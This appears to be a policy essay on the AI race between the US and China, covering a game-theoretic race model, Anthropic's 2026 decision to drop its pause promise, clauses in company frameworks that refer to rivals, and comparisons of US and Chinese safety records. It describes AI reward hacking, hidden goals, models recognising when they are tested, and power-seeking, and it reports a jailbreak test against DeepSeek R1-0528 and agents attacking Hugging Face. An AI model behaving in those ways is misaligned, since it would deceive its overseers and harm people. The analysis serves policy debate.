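Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

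- Value of overtaking: just under *s* − Δ, its own chance of success
- Value of letting the leader win: *s*(1 − *e*)

Overtaking benefits the rival only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ ÷ *e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ ÷ *e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving its rival a reason to cut corners and overtake it.

| Lead (Δ) | Rival's enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
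|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the second row, the rival would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win. It would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the rival.

Doubling the lead increases the leader's safety by the same amount as halving the rival's enmity. The result therefore supports both protecting the American lead and reducing hostility between the two countries. A policy that lengthens the lead can also fail to improve safety if it increases enmity. If export controls lengthened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader could still maintain a safety level of only 0.4.

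Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the overall chance of disaster when the teams' capabilities are random. Their formulas give these results if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

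In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams and when the teams know who is ahead. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know where it stands has more reason to be careful, because it might win without taking the extra risk. By this reasoning, public tests that rank American and Chinese models could add to the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

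The danger is smaller when skill matters more than cutting corners. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead, the 67% risk for two fully hostile teams would fall to 42%.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Real developers have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities, are more hostile to some rivals than to others, and adjust their precautions over time. The model also includes no government that could set a minimum level of safety for everyone, and no way for a follower to copy the leader.

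The model's results are hard to apply to the real lead because nobody knows where a seven-month lead would fall on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, each additional unit of safety also slows a developer by the same amount. In practice, publishing a safety plan or testing a finished AI system slows a frontier lab very little, so developers have much less reason to skip these precautions than to skip a long pause.

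Enmity could also be higher than the model allows. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Anyone who took the slogan literally would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, which means enmity above 1. The three feared that officials who thought this way about AI might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

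### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The framework listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

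On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped the promise to pause. The company defends the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

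Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model was dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Meeting the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments put competitiveness first. If the race argument helped create that climate, it contributed to the change, even though Anthropic competes with American companies as well as Chinese ones.

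An Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones:

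- If it has a clear lead with a model that could dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer thinks its lead is significant.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
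- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise about a clear lead is very close to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, because under it the company will be only as cautious as its lead allows.

How much changed in practice is disputed. Williams and Freund note that the old framework already had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but by the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it already had. The largest practical loss was probably in future security, since protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

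Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also think the old promise gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since admitting it would force a pause. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer trust any lab's safety commitments.

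In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company can do that, so the clarification does not replace the promise. The episode is good evidence that competition weakens companies' promises, but much weaker evidence that it had made Anthropic's existing models less safe.

### Other companies' clauses about rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026 OpenAI called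 the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Such clauses are common. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all considered how much risk their models added beyond that posed by models competitors had already released. The reasoning is that if a dangerous model is already available, a second one adds little risk.

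An invented example shows the problem with this reasoning. Three companies block 99% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60%. Anyone the three turn away can go to the fourth, so each of the three could start blocking only 65% and argue that it had added very little risk. All three would still be more protective than the worst company, as OpenAI promises to be, but the least careful developer would have set the standard for everyone. If that developer later raised its rate above 65%, the other three would become the least protective.

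These clauses allow companies to weaken their safeguards, but they do not prove that any company has done so. Grades from outside reviewers give some idea of actual practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded eight companies that its reviewers had also graded the previous winter. OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received lower grades than before, Meta received a higher one, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba stayed the same. A race to the bottom could produce this pattern, but so could stricter marking, and Anthropic kept its C+ despite dropping its promise.

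### Abiri's case on national security

Many supporters of light rules would accept some weakening of safeguards because they expect the lead to make the country more secure. This expectation rests on an older theory from the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who thought a great imbalance of power kept the peace because the stronger side could get its way without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to attack.

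Abiri disputes this expectation. He calls the policy of giving up oversight to gain speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes a country less secure over every period that matters. He considers three periods, which he takes from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony.

Abiri's near-term worries are cyberattacks and disinformation that costs little to produce. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices. His remedies include tamper-evident labels that record an image's origin, disclosure of how social media platforms choose what to show users, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. He argues that companies will not do enough of this voluntarily.

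These remedies would do little against a Russian agency running an open-weight model on its own computers, though platforms could still check what it posted. They would have almost no effect on how fast a lab can train its next model. Abiri is right that a general preference for light rules would rule them out, but a supporter of the race argument could accept all of them without giving up any of the capability lead.

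In the one to three years after that, he expects AI to help more people make biological weapons. He wants tests before release, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and export controls on dangerous tools. His case is strongest here, because a lead over China would not protect Americans from a terrorist using an American model.

Open-weight models limit what American safeguards can do. Suppose an American lab builds a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and guards it well. If a Chinese lab releases an equally capable but poorly guarded open-weight model seven months later, the American safeguards have given the world seven months to prepare vaccines and improve DNA screening. A longer lead would give it more time, but only if the American model were well guarded.

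Abiri fears that, in the long term, governments will hurry to deploy AI that nobody can control. He also blames the race for the weakness of international agreements. In the Bletchley Declaration, signed at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, governments made only one firm commitment, to meet again.

Abiri's conclusion depends heavily on his belief that leads last only months. He concedes that giving up oversight "might prove rational" if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research can accept most of his evidence and still think a year would be enough to bring such benefits. Abiri also argues mostly against removing oversight altogether, whereas most real disputes are about how much to have. Even Trump's action plan kept government testing and some screening of DNA orders.

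Organski's theory works best when both sides can see who is stronger. The American lead in AI models is short and hard to measure, and no public evidence shows how much military power it brings, so it might not deter China.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that racing to superintelligence exposes the United States to the dangers of being overtaken, going to war, and losing control of AI.

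At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. But China could also overtake the United States if the US did not race, so the risk of losing counts against racing only if American efforts make China try harder than it otherwise would. Rendall and colleagues think American efforts might do so, since China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence.

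A race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which could lead to war. A nuclear power falling behind might also hand some launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, designed to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI in that role could miss something people would understand at once, or an enemy could manipulate it.

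Rendall and colleagues also recall that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A country might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage in AI. Safety rules for American labs would do little to reduce this danger. Better communication between the US and Chinese governments and agreements on military uses of AI would probably help more.

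Some consider loss of control the newest and possibly the worst danger. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for behaviour they want, but an AI can find unintended ways to earn the reward. Very different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training. Developers may not find out which goal the AI has until they deploy it, especially because the best models can often tell when someone is testing them. A superintelligent AI could harm people without hating them, for example by using resources they need.

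Researchers disagree about how likely power-seeking AI is to emerge. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of it emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it comes from people who know the technology, and few industries would ignore such a warning from their own experts.

A race makes this danger worse by leaving less time for safety research and drawing money and staff away from it. Secrecy also makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. And the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each of ten developers had a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would make that mistake would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

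Rendall and colleagues favour safety research that the United States could do alone and then share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. A method for keeping AI under control would be worth sharing for the same reason. But some methods for controlling a model also make it more useful, and sharing those could help a rival catch up.

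### Whether restraint helps less careful developers

Supporters of racing often reply that someone will build powerful AI anyway, and that it is better for careful developers to build it first. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much less careful other developers would be.

In an invented example, if the United States races, it has an 85% chance of building superintelligence before China and, if it is first, an 85% chance of avoiding disaster. If it takes more care, its chance of being first falls to 70%, but its chance of then avoiding disaster rises to 95%. The table shows the total chance of disaster, whichever country is first.

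| Chance that China would avoid disaster if it were first | Disaster if the US races | Disaster if the US takes more care |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 24.8% | 27.5% |

Racing reduces the chance of disaster only if China would have less than about a 38% chance of avoiding one. Someone who thinks a successful Chinese superintelligence would also be terrible could favour racing even if that chance were higher, for the same reason that enmity matters in *Racing to the Precipice*.

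The race argument also depends on who slows down. If a single American lab pauses, the main beneficiary is usually another American lab, whereas a law that slows all American labs benefits Chinese ones. Anthropic's defence of its new policy is mainly about one company acting alone, so it gives much less support to opponents of a law that would bind all its American competitors. Anthropic wrote that the best way to apply its recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee every relevant frontier developer.

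### American and Chinese models compared

The best-known evidence that Chinese developers are less careful comes from CAISI, the US government's testing body. It tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, released in May 2025, using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

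That gap is very large, but it measures how easily people could misuse one model with one technique, not whether DeepSeek could keep control of a much more powerful system. A lab can train a model to refuse more requests without understanding the model's goals any better. R1-0528 was also open-weight, so a determined user could have removed its safeguards even if it had refused every request.

Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. It also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on those weapon risks. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls on them, but an analysis of 857 model releases up to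 September 2026 also found that very few came with a safety report.

The Future of Life Institute grades safety more broadly, including how companies assess risks and plan to address them. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it has no obvious reason to favour American labs. A score of about 2 on its scale is a C.

| Company | Country | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
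| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

Counting Google DeepMind as American, the five American companies average 1.78 on the index and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba, so an American winner would not necessarily be a careful one. Judging by the index, fairly little safety would be lost if Anthropic held back and OpenAI or Google took its place, but much more would be lost if xAI took its place.

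The gap between the countries may also be narrowing, since Tencent and Moonshot have recently taken more care with their models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, which has one of the better grades. Its agents may have been more capable than those of Chinese labs, so the attack does not show that OpenAI is less careful. But a developer with better grades than its rivals may still not be safe enough, and even Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

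The evidence supports the claims that most Chinese models are easier to misuse and that Chinese labs publish less about safety. It is much less informative about how likely each country's labs would be to lose control of a superintelligent system, which matters most in the invented example above.

### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

The other main reply is that a lead gives careful developers time. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead on safety work when AI became dangerous. Anthropic makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

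Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China might attack before the United States could use its lead, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They also question whether an American government would use the lead for safety work, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

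AI companies' past behaviour gives some evidence about whether racing weakens safeguards. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then tested and adjusted it for more than six months before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to speed up a race. OpenAI still started one when it released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview let the makers of Firefox and others fix security flaws before attackers had a model as good at finding them.

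In all these cases the companies delayed a release and lost customers and publicity as a result. They could keep developing better models in the meantime, so they gave up little or none of their capability lead. Still, the Mythos case shows that even this kind of delay can provide useful time. If a Chinese lab had openly released an equally capable model a week later, the partners would have had almost no time to fix anything.

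Delays in development are rarer and more recent. The main example is Anthropic, which delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is between a sixth and a little over a quarter of an American lead of five to eight months, but the United States did not lose that much of its lead, because other American labs carried on.

Several competing companies share the American lead of about seven months over Chinese models, and each has to worry about its nearest American rival as well as about China. This complicates the claim that a national lead gives developers time for safety. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead, for example, applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. An American rival could be about to build one even if every Chinese lab were two years behind.

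American labs would therefore need an agreement among themselves, or a law binding them all, to use the national lead for safety. The White House accord of September 2026 set no limit on their pace. Amodei's proposal for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would use some of the lead for safety, but Congress has not passed it. Opponents of such laws often cite the need to stay ahead of China.
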